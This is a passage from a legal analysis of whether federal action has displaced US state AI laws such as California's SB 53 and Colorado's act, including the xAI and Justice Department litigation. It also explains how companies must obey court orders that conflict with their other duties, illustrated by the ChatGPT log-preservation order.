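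Industry groups supported the inquiry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*. Their argument is strongest for AI that helps run a network, because a state rule restricting the software that a phone company uses to route calls could hinder the service itself. SB 53 does not do this, since publishing a safety framework does not stop anyone from offering phone service. *Louisiana* also weighs against the FCC, because the Court in that case rejected the agency's attempt to go beyond the same statute.

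### Conditions on broadband grants

A grant condition affects a state's budget but leaves its AI law in force. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet connections. The program was expected to have about $21 billion left after its first round. *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that NTIA must specify which states cannot use the remaining money because of "onerous" AI laws.

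NTIA has repeatedly delayed that decision. It missed its expected date of March 11, and its head then told Congress to expect guidance in the summer (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). On September 3, NTIA announced a new round of construction grants but left other uses of the money to "subsequent guidance" (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). States were still waiting at the end of September (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). NTIA does not appear to have excluded any state over its AI laws by early December.

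A dispute over other conditions in the same program suggests what could follow. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that in early November the state accepted its broadband money but said it still wanted to enforce its rules on basic phone service and on net neutrality, which requires internet providers to treat traffic equally. Two days after that article, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the state's objections had not persuaded the agency. Advocacy groups had urged California to refuse the $1.4 billion for fear of losing its own regulations.

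If a state gives up a federal grant to keep its AI law, developers' duties don't change. If it takes the money and agrees not to enforce the law, developers need to know whether the agreement binds the state and how long it lasts. The Supreme Court allows conditions on federal grants, but they must be clear, relate to the program's purpose and not coerce the state. The administration can argue that a condition on broadband grants relates to their purpose because rules that slow AI also reduce demand for fast networks, but the link between safety reporting and rural internet access is weak.

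### Burdens on interstate commerce

A developer can also challenge a state law without relying on a federal statute. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have long inferred from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses. Courts can also strike down a law that doesn't discriminate if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

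The Supreme Court considered both rules in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small enclosures. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. The producers argued that a state may not control conduct beyond its borders. The justices unanimously rejected that as a general rule, because many valid state laws affect business elsewhere. By five votes to four, they also upheld the dismissal of the claim that the law's burdens outweighed its benefits, though the five disagreed about why. Most justices still accepted that judges could weigh burdens against benefits in some cases.

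SB 53 would probably survive this challenge. It does not favor California companies, and many of the companies it covers are based there. Publishing a framework costs little for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the law's purpose is to prevent mass casualties. A developer's best argument is that the law reaches too far outside California, because it has no express geographical limit and its reports on internal use may have to cover a Texas data center. *Ross* left open a challenge to a law that directly regulates outside transactions by people with no connection to the state. A company with no office or customers in California could use that argument, but the San Francisco developer in the earlier examples could not.

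### Compelled speech

SB 53 is more vulnerable under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer's advertisement to disclose that clients who lost might still owe court costs. Under that decision, courts uphold a requirement to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's own services if it reasonably serves a legitimate interest and is not too burdensome. They usually apply a much stricter test to other compelled speech.

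A California law required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to express views on controversial questions, not just disclose facts about a product.

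The basic release report under SB 53, which covers things like a model's intended uses, looks more like Ohio's rule for lawyers. The safety framework is a closer case. A developer could argue that whether AI might cause a catastrophe is contested, and that the state has forced it to join the debate on terms the legislature chose. California could answer that the law requires a company to describe its own tests and safeguards, and leaves it free to conclude that the danger is small. That answer is fairly strong for the description of tests but weaker for the summaries of catastrophic risk, which require a judgment about future harm. A court could strike down the requirement to publish those summaries and still uphold the requirement to report incidents confidentially to the state.

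### A national rule or state rules?

The strongest argument for a single national rule is that developers usually release the same model everywhere, so the strictest large state can set the terms for the whole country, including people who did not elect its legislature. The federal government also holds the classified knowledge needed to judge some weapons risks, and one federal office could receive incident reports faster than several state offices could share them. In *Durnell*, the Supreme Court similarly described the commercial value of selling a product nationwide under a single label. These are good reasons for Congress to set a standard, but much weaker reasons to remove state rules before a federal standard exists, because developers would then have no general duty to report dangerous incidents to anyone.

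The strongest argument for state authority is that the states have acted while Congress has not, and they have built on one another's laws. Congress could later choose whichever version works best. An industry also has a harder time influencing several regulators than one. Justice Thomas warned in *Durnell* that large companies often shape agency rules to keep out smaller competitors, and Justice Jackson argued that state lawsuits can push manufacturers to learn about the dangers of their products.

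Differences among the state safety statutes seem to have burdened developers only modestly so far, because a developer can usually meet all of them by following the strictest. The case for a national rule would be much stronger if one state prohibited a safety measure that another required, or if states set incompatible technical limits for the same model.

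## Have federal moves against state AI laws released developers from them?

Federal moves against state AI laws have released developers from almost none of them. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no statute overriding state AI laws, and no court appears to have struck one down at the federal government's request. The only real interruption is in Colorado, where the state agreed to a court order that stops its attorney general from enforcing its law on automated decisions while a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI is pending. California and Minnesota fought similar lawsuits, and their laws have stayed in force.

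### Congress and the White House

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate rewrote this moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025 to remove it. The amendment's sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, is a Republican from Tennessee, which has a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices.

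President Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. On January 9, 2026, the attorney general issued a Justice Department memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), creating the task force that the order called for. Under the memo, the task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the president's policy. It may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The preemption argument has little basis, since there are almost no federal regulations on AI.

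The memo's main objection to state AI laws is that 50 sets of rules make compliance hard, especially for start-ups. That objection applies more to Colorado's law, which covers developers of any size, than to California's SB 53, which mainly burdens large companies.

*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had still not released its list of "onerous" state laws as of April 29, 2026, although the list was due by March 11. On March 20 the White House published the legislative framework that the order had requested, which asked Congress to override state AI laws because the president could not do so alone.

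Two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill in June. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and for three years it would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That wording would probably suspend SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, but it would be less likely to reach Colorado's law, which regulates how companies use AI to make decisions about people.

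House proposals in November 2026 would instead keep state laws that are stricter than the federal standard. Under such a statute, a developer would owe both the new federal duties and any stricter state duties.

The Democrats' victory in the November midterms makes broad preemption less likely. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and a new preemption bill would need Democratic votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. President Trump has little reason to sign a bill that leaves the strictest state laws in place. So developers should plan on the state laws remaining in force through 2027.

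### xAI's case against Colorado

*xAI v. Weiser* is the only AI case that the Justice Department is known to have joined as a party. xAI, which makes the Grok model, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on April 9, 2026, 82 days before the state's 2024 AI act was due to take effect. The act required developers of "high-risk" systems, which play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". It defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. A rule that looks neutral can have such an impact if it harms one group more than others.

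Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) summarizes xAI's arguments against the Colorado act. The company claimed that the act violated the First Amendment by forcing it to change what Grok expresses to suit the state's view of fairness, which would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining" the model. It also claimed that the act burdened interstate commerce by covering any system that affected even one Colorado resident, and that terms such as "reasonable care" were too vague to follow. It argued that the act violated the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause, which limits a state's power to treat people differently by race or sex, because the definition of algorithmic discrimination exempted systems used to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

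The state's own leaders had doubts about the act. xAI (2026) pointed out in its complaint that Weiser and Governor Jared Polis had asked the legislature in May 2025 to delay it until January 2027.

The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) calls this the administration's first move in court to limit state power over AI. The department joined under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which lets the United States enter an equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important to the public. It raised only equal protection claims, and did not argue that federal law preempted Colorado's act or that the state act burdened interstate commerce.

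The Justice Department (2026) claims that the diversity exemption authorizes discrimination. It also makes the more ambitious argument that a state is in effect making companies discriminate on purpose when it requires them to prevent unintentional differences between groups.

Suppose the San Francisco developer from the earlier examples sells a résumé-ranking tool to an employer in Denver. From 100 men and 100 women, the tool picks 30 men and 20 women for interviews. If the developer fears liability for that gap and raises women's scores until the tool picks 25 of each, five men lose interviews because of their sex.

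### When obeying the state law would be illegal

Most challenges to state AI laws allege that compliance is expensive or intrusive, but under the Justice Department's theory, complying with the state law would itself be unlawful discrimination.

The Equal Protection Clause binds only governments, but federal civil rights statutes also bind private companies. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex, and specifically to adjust employment test scores on those grounds. It leaves state employment laws in force except where they require or permit something that Title VII prohibits. If the only way to obey Colorado's act were to adjust scores by sex, the Denver employer would face a true conflict between state and federal law. Federal law would prevail, and the developer would be selling a tool that no employer could lawfully use.

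Colorado has not yet replied to this argument in court. The pause in the case suspended the state's deadline to answer, and the attorney general's office declined to comment, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The state could base a reply on the text of the act.

Its best point is that the act required reasonable care against *unlawful* differences, not equal results. A developer can take such care without changing anyone's score because of sex. For example, if the tool lowers a person's score for any gap in their work history, which hurts more women than men and predicts little about performance, the developer could remove that criterion for everyone.

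The Justice Department could answer that a developer who drops a criterion to close a gap is still acting because of sex. The Supreme Court gave that argument some support in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), when it ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because white firefighters had outscored minority candidates. But the Court also said that, before using a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to everyone. That helps Colorado, because its act mostly concerned the design and testing of systems.

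Colorado could also argue that the theory is too broad. Title VII itself has long made employers liable for some practices that are neutral on their face but disproportionately exclude one group, unless the needs of the job justify them. If Colorado's rule compels discrimination, the federal rule would seem to do so too. Barnes & Thornburg notes that the theory, if it succeeded, could limit federal agencies as well as states.

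The diversity exemption is harder for Colorado to defend because it treats the same conduct differently depending on whether its aim is diversity. The state could answer that the exemption only covers widening a pool of candidates and does not excuse conduct that other civil rights laws forbid. Even if the state lost, a court could strike out the exemption and leave the duty of care in place, in which case a developer would gain little.

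### Whom the Colorado order protects

No judge has ruled on any of these arguments. On the day the Justice Department joined the case, the parties asked the court to pause it, because the legislature might soon replace the act. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* includes the text of the order, which is broader than some summaries suggest.

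The order bars the attorney general from beginning enforcement or an investigation over violations of the 2024 act or any law replacing it that the legislature enacted in the same session. It covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. Unless the court changes the order, the attorney general therefore cannot act later on violations that occur during the pause.

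Cooper and colleagues describe the arrangement as a promise not to enforce the act against xAI, but the order isn't limited to xAI. As written, it gives the same protection to a small software company in Boulder that isn't a party to the lawsuit. That company has less control over its protection than xAI, though, because the parties could ask the court to end the pause without consulting it.

The protection will also end for everyone else 14 days after the ruling, even if xAI wins. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. An injunction won by xAI might therefore protect only xAI, and the Boulder company could be exposed two weeks after the ruling. This is less certain because the Justice Department is also in the case and could argue that complete relief for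 the United States means blocking enforcement against everyone.

The April order binds only the attorney general, who is also the only official able to enforce the replacement act's disclosure duties. It does not stop a rejected job applicant from suing for discrimination under existing Colorado law. The replacement act, signed on May 14, has a separate section on such lawsuits. Under the Colorado General Assembly's text, the court must divide fault between the developer and the company that used its tool. Developers are liable only for uses they intended, marketed or contracted for. A contract that shifts a developer's liability for its own discrimination to its customer is generally void.

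### The replacement and the old act

Colorado's new law eliminates the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also lacks the diversity exemption, so both claims in the Justice Department's lawsuit now challenge provisions that the legislature has voted to delete.

xAI may amend its complaint, and could argue that the new disclosure duties compel speech. It would first have to show that the law applies to it, and the law has an exemption for general chatbots. If Grok qualifies, xAI may have no injury to complain of.

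Read literally, Colorado's replacement act left the 2024 act to start on June 30, 2026 and remain in force for six months. The replacement repeals the old text in its first section, but its effective-date clause postpones that section, apart from some rulemaking powers and a minor procedural provision, until January 1, 2027. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended this, and Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) takes the usual view that the 2024 act will not take effect. The question matters little in practice because the April order bars the attorney general from enforcing either version.

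The docket, last updated on November 16, shows only one development in the case since April, the withdrawal of a lawyer in October. xAI must file its request for an injunction within 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules under the new law. The attorney general published draft rules in August and revised them in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the final version would not appear until shortly before the law takes effect.

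The legislature's deadline for the main rules is January 1, 2027. If the attorney general adopts them that day, xAI will have until January 29 to file. The court will then need time for written arguments and possibly a hearing, so the pause could easily last into the spring. Weiser's term ends in January, but the order should bind the next attorney general too, because xAI sued the office rather than the person.

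Companies could easily miss the pause, because the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page gives January 1, 2027 as the start date and does not mention the court's order. The page also describes a separate chatbot safety law that starts on the same day. A developer could argue that the pause covers this law too, since it amends the same part of the state code, but the parties were discussing a rewrite of the discrimination law when they agreed to the order. A company that runs a chatbot for Colorado users should not assume the pause protects it.

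### Minnesota and California

The Justice Department has also supported xAI in Minnesota. Minnesota bans "nudification" technology, which makes realistic images of a person's intimate parts from a picture that did not show them. The penalty is $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it restricts free speech. In August the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its views in a case without becoming a party, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

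The support did not win xAI an injunction. AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, reports that the court refused emergency relief on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4. The judge denied the requests mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed to sue. The judge also found no irreparable harm (harm that a later ruling could not repair) and did not consider whether the ban violates the First Amendment. xAI appealed on September 4, and the ban applies to xAI and everyone else while the appeal is pending.

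In California, xAI sued on its own to challenge a law that requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data. The company argues that the law destroys its trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026, a federal court refused to block the law, as PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* reports, and xAI's appeal was pending in late April.

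The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over any California AI law by early December, including SB 53, the most important state safety statute already in force. SB 53 would be an obvious target for a task force created to challenge such laws.

### What a developer owes on a given day

A state duty can be in force while a lawsuit against it is pending, and most of the contested duties are in force. The table shows their status on December 5, 2026.

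| State law | Position on December 5, 2026 | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (safety frameworks and incident reports) | In force | A federal statute or a successful lawsuit |
| California training-data law | In force, under challenge | xAI's appeal |
| Minnesota nudification ban | In force, under challenge | xAI's appeal |
| Colorado 2024 act | Probably never started; attorney general may not enforce it | Replacement takes over on January 1, 2027 |
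| Colorado SB 26-189 | Starts January 1, 2027; attorney general may not yet enforce it | Ends 14 days after the ruling on xAI's request |
| New York and Illinois safety acts | Start January 1, 2027 | A federal statute or a successful lawsuit |

On that day, the San Francisco developer must follow its published safety framework, report critical incidents to California and disclose information about its training data. It must also keep its image tools from producing nudified pictures in Minnesota. If it breaks any of these rules, it cannot defend itself by pointing to the executive order, the task force or a bill in Congress.

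From January 1 the developer must give its Colorado customers documentation about its résumé-ranking tool, but the attorney general cannot penalize it for failing to do so during the pause. Customers will still want the documents, because they need them to tell rejected applicants how the tool was used. If an applicant sues for discrimination, records of how the developer tested the tool may be its best defense.

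General consumer protection law also remains fully in force, barely affected by the federal campaign. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in their own courts, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). They allege that the company violated state laws against unfair and deceptive practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. Those laws apply to every kind of business, so even a federal ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models" might not stop such cases.

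## What must a company do when a court order collides with its other duties?

A company must obey a court order addressed to it until a court changes the order, even if the order is wrong or obeying it breaks a promise to someone else. The company can ask the court to narrow, suspend or cancel the order, but it must normally keep obeying while the request is pending. Obeying protects the company from punishment by that court, but not always from the customers, employees or partners whose claims it had to set aside, so it also has to work out who will bear the cost.

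### Why a wrong order still binds

In 1946 the federal government was running the country's soft-coal mines, which it had seized during a labor dispute. When the miners' union announced it would end its contract with the government, a judge temporarily ordered the union and its president, John L. Lewis, not to encourage a strike. The miners struck anyway. The union argued the judge had no power to issue the order, because Congress had barred federal courts from issuing most injunctions in labor disputes.

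In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court held that the federal ban on injunctions in labor disputes did not cover a dispute with the government over mines it was running. The Court added that the union would have been guilty of criminal contempt even if the ban had applied. A judge may issue an order to preserve the existing situation while deciding whether the court has power over a case, and the parties must obey that order "until it is reversed by orderly and proper proceedings". The Court upheld a $10,000 fine against the union's president, John L. Lewis, and reduced the union's fine from $3.5 million to $700,000, on condition that the union obeyed.

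The Court applied the rule more harshly in *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967). In April 1963 an Alabama judge, without hearing the other side, forbade Martin Luther King Jr. and other civil rights leaders to march in Birmingham without a permit. They marched on Good Friday and Easter Sunday, and the judge sentenced them to five days in jail. The Supreme Court upheld the sentences five to four because the marchers had not first asked a court to lift the order. Two years later, in *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham*, the Court overturned the conviction of one of the marchers, Fred Shuttlesworth, for violating the city's permit ordinance in the Good Friday march. The city had applied the ordinance unconstitutionally, which was a defense to violating the ordinance but not to violating the judge's order.

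The argument for the rule is that court orders would mean little if each party could decide whether they were valid. The objection is that a wrong order can do its damage before any court corrects it. For example, a march planned for Easter loses much of its point if it is delayed until June.

The rule does not protect an order from a court that plainly lacks power over the case, and *Walker* left open the possibility of disobeying an order that is "transparently invalid". The majority also said that the case would have been different if the marchers had challenged the order and met with delay. If a higher court reverses an order, a company generally no longer owes the other side compensation for civil contempt, but a criminal punishment can still stand.

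Courts treat orders to hand over information somewhat differently, because a later ruling can't undo a disclosure. In *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* (2009), the Supreme Court described defying a disclosure order as a recognized way to get it reviewed. A company that refuses and accepts the penalty can appeal immediately if the penalty amounts to criminal contempt. If the appeal fails, the penalty stands.

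### Contempt and the defense of inability

Federal courts generally hold a company in civil contempt if the order was clear, the evidence of a breach is clear and convincing, and the company did not make reasonable efforts to comply. Good intentions are not a defense to civil contempt. In *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper Co.* (1949), an employer under an order to obey the federal wage law adopted new pay schemes that broke the law in ways the order did not mention. The Supreme Court held that the employer could still be in contempt, since it could have asked the judge what the order meant before acting. Criminal contempt is harder to establish because it requires proof of willful disobedience beyond a reasonable doubt.

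A company has some protection when a court order is vague. Under *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), a court should not hold a company in civil contempt if there was a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order prohibited its conduct. The test is objective, so a sincere but unreasonable reading of the order does not protect the company.

A company that cannot comply with a court order is not in civil contempt, but it has to produce evidence of its inability. In *United States v. Rylander* (1983), a company president who had not turned over business records to the tax authorities refused to explain why at his contempt hearing, citing his right not to incriminate himself. The Supreme Court held that his silence could not take the place of evidence. Expense and inconvenience rarely amount to inability, and courts are unsympathetic to a company that caused its own inability. An AI developer whose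 software deletes chat logs automatically should therefore have an engineer explain under oath what the system can save and how long a change would take, and should save whatever it can in the meantime.

A company that can comply with a court order only by breaking another law is in a different position from one that cannot comply at all. It should tell the judge which law it would break and ask for relief before the deadline. If it waits until the contempt hearing, the conflict may look like an excuse.

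### Who pays when a company obeys

In the 1970s the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency, collected reports of accidents involving television sets. Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency decided to release them. The manufacturers persuaded a federal judge in Delaware to forbid the release. Consumers Union, which was not a party to that case, sued the agency for the documents in another court.

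In *GTE Sylvania v. Consumers Union* (1980), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an agency did not violate the Freedom of Information Act by obeying an injunction against releasing records. The act lets courts order the release of records that an agency has "improperly" withheld, and an agency that obeys an injunction has not acted improperly because it has no choice. The decision interprets one word in one statute, but the reasoning should help any company that a court has ordered to do what another law penalizes only when done without justification.

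The result was different in *W.R. Grace & Co. v. Local Union 759* (1983). The company's union contract required layoffs by seniority. To settle a federal finding of discrimination, the company then promised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that layoffs would not reduce the proportion of women at its Mississippi plant. A trial judge ruled that the settlement overrode the contract, so the company laid off some men who had more seniority than the women it kept. An appeals court later reversed the ruling, and an arbitrator awarded the men back pay.

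The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the award. It accepted that following the union contract would have risked contempt, but held that the dilemma was "of the Company's own making" because the company had voluntarily made two conflicting promises. The judge's ruling determined whom the company could lay off, but the company still had to pay for breaking the union contract.

Similarly, under general contract law, a court order can excuse a party from performing a contract, but usually only if the party was not at fault in bringing the order about. Suppose the San Francisco developer from the earlier examples promises a bank, without exceptions, that it will delete the bank's prompts within 30 days. It then settles a lawsuit by promising a publisher that it will keep every prompt, and a court enforces the settlement. The developer must keep the prompts, and the bank has a good claim for damages.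 The bank's claim would be much weaker if its contract had allowed the developer to keep prompts when the law requires it.

### Opposite orders on the same day

Two courts can reach opposite results about the same agency, as they did in 2026 over the Pentagon's treatment of the AI developer Anthropic. The conflict is most severe when both courts give orders to the same party. On April 7, 2023, a federal judge in Texas suspended the Food and Drug Administration's 2000 approval of the abortion drug mifepristone, but delayed the suspension for seven days so the government could appeal. That evening, a federal judge in Washington State ordered the agency not to reduce the drug's availability in 17 states and the District of Columbia.

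It was unclear whether the agency could have obeyed both orders. The Texas ruling suspended an approval without telling the agency to do anything, so the agency might have obeyed both by taking no action. But selling an unapproved drug across state lines is illegal, so the drug's legal status would have changed in the 17 states anyway. The manufacturer, Danco, had more to lose because the Washington order restrained the agency but did not give Danco a right to sell an unapproved drug.

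The government appealed the Texas ruling and asked the Washington judge to clarify his order. On April 12 a federal appeals court restored the approval but not the agency's later decisions making the drug easier to get, such as allowing it to be sent by mail. The next day the Washington judge replied that his order applied regardless of the Texas and appeals court rulings. The agency would then have had to enforce the old restrictions while leaving the newer rules untouched in 17 states. On April 21 the Supreme Court ended the conflict by suspending the entire Texas ruling while the appeal continued. In June 2024 it unanimously held that the doctors who brought the Texas case had no right to sue.

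No court decided which order took priority. The two trial courts had equal rank and answered to different appeals courts, so only the Supreme Court could resolve the disagreement for both. A company in this position should ask both trial judges and both appeals courts for relief at once, and tell each court about both orders.

### Tools for escaping a conflict

A company has several ways to ask a court for help, and each suits a different problem.

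| Tool | What it does | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | Suspends an order, usually during an appeal | The company has a strong case and faces harm that a later ruling could not repair |
| Clarification | Gives the judge's explanation of the order | The wording leaves real doubt and the company asks before acting |
| Modification | Changes the order's scope or length | Facts have changed, or a narrower order would serve the same purpose |
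| Protective order | Limits what a party must disclose in a lawsuit, or who may see it | The problem is burden or confidentiality |
| Interpleader | Makes rival claimants to the same money or property settle their claims in one case | The company holds the asset and accepts that it owes it to someone |
| Joinder of absent parties | Brings an outsider into the case so that the ruling binds it too | The court has power over the outsider |
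| Declaratory judgment | States the parties' rights without ordering anyone to act | A concrete dispute exists, even if nobody has broken the law yet |

The company should normally ask the trial judge for a stay before it asks an appeals court. Under *Nken v. Holder* (2009), federal courts consider the company's chance of winning, its risk of irreparable harm, the harm a stay would do to others and the public interest.

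Joinder, which brings an outsider into a lawsuit, is the tool that most directly addresses conflicting duties. The federal rule covers an outsider whose absence could leave a party with "inconsistent obligations". If the publisher sues to make the San Francisco developer keep its logs, for example, the developer can ask the judge to bring in the bank that wants them deleted. This is harder when the outsider is a state, because states are immune from many lawsuits in federal court.

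Interpleader applies only when rival claimants demand the same asset. For example, if two publishers claim to own the same articles and both demand the license fee, the developer can ask one court to decide who gets it. The developer cannot use interpleader to resolve a conflict between two regulators, because they are demanding different conduct.

A declaratory judgment is most useful before a deadline arrives. In *MedImmune v. Genentech* (2007), the Supreme Court allowed a drug maker that was paying royalties under protest to challenge a patent without first breaching its license. A developer that doubts whether its federal contract excuses it from a state's reporting rule could use the same approach, though the ruling might take a year or more.

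### Who benefits from an injunction

An injunction binds the parties, their agents and employees, and others who knowingly help them disobey it. Until 2025, some federal judges also issued universal injunctions, which stopped the government from enforcing a policy against anyone. A company could therefore benefit from a competitor's lawsuit without suing.

In *Trump v. CASA*, decided six to three on June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court largely ended injunctions that protect everyone rather than only the plaintiffs. The ruling may limit any injunction xAI wins in Colorado to xAI itself. Three trial judges had issued nationwide injunctions against President Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. Justice Barrett reasoned that the Judiciary Act of 1789 gave federal courts only the kinds of remedies that English and early American courts of equity had used, and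 she found no historical counterpart to an injunction protecting everyone. A court may still give the plaintiffs complete relief even if others benefit incidentally, as when an order to turn down loud music for one plaintiff also makes the street quieter for other neighbors.

In most AI cases, however, a judge can shield one company from a law and leave it in force for the rest. To get the same protection, another developer would have to sue, join the case, or belong to a trade association or a class of plaintiffs that won its own relief. A competitor's victory on appeal would still help, because the appeals court's reasoning binds the trial judges below it in later cases. But that victory would not suspend the law for the developer in the meantime.

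Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that a government could keep enforcing an unlawful policy against everyone who had not sued. The majority left some broader remedies open, including class actions and the power of courts to set aside federal agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act. The ruling would not have prevented the mifepristone clash, because the Texas judge relied on that act and the Washington judge had already limited his order to the places that had sued.

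### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

The copyright litigation between *The New York Times* and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shows how these rules apply to an AI developer. The newspaper sued in December 2023, and other news organizations brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted records of ChatGPT's answers to see how often it reproduced their articles, but OpenAI was routinely deleting conversations that users had chosen not to keep.

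In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises the exchange of evidence in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. She asked whether it could set aside the deleted chats or make them anonymous, and asked for a legal reason "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". She received no clear answer. On May 13, 2025, she ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or "numerous privacy laws and regulations" might require it (Wang, 2025).

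The order affected deletion promises that OpenAI had made to hundreds of millions of people. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days and data sent through its API, the interface that lets other companies build on its models, after 30 days. Both promises had an exception for data that the law requires OpenAI to keep, so the order frustrated users who expected deletion but probably did not put OpenAI in breach of its terms. W.R. Grace had no comparable exception.

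The conflict with privacy law was also less clear than OpenAI suggested. In a letter dated the day after the order, OpenAI (2025) told the judge that she was requiring it to disregard "legal, contractual, regulatory, and ethical commitments". OpenAI did not name a statute that keeping the data would violate, either in that letter or in its later objection. California's privacy law, as explained earlier, allows a business to keep data that it needs to meet a legal obligation. European law was a harder question, because a European regulator need not accept an American court order as a sufficient reason to keep data. On its website, OpenAI responded to the question of whether the order violated European privacy law by saying only that it was complying because "we must follow the law" and was challenging the demand.

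OpenAI followed the course *Walker* requires. It said it was taking the steps it could to comply, and asked the judge to cancel the order or suspend it until a hearing on May 27. Wang (2025) refused on May 16, worried that someone who had used ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence. But she invited proposals for a narrower order and for testing whether deleted chats differed from the rest.

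At the hearing, the judge clarified that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations. OpenAI said the order also did not affect ChatGPT Edu customers or business customers with zero-data-retention agreements, whose prompts and answers it never stored. The order still covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most API customers.

OpenAI then took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who could overturn the order only if it was clearly erroneous or contrary to law. OpenAI's (2025) strongest argument was that the plaintiffs had no evidence that users were deleting chats to hide copying. It also argued that it already had tens of billions of conversations to sample from. On June 26 Judge Stein left the order in place, calling it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright,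 according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

Users had almost no say in the case. Law360's *OpenAI: ChatGPT Output Preservation ‘Unprecedented’ Privacy Violation* reported that Jason Bramble, president of Spark Innovations, tried to join the lawsuit to oppose the order. The judge denied his request on procedural grounds. Adding hundreds of millions of users as parties would have been impractical, so their privacy depended on the arguments of OpenAI, which also had its own reasons to oppose the order.

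### How the duty to keep new chats ended

The parties ended most of the conflict by agreement. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on October 9, ended OpenAI's general duty to save new data as of September 26. OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving data from accounts linked to a list of several dozen website domains, wherever the requests came from.

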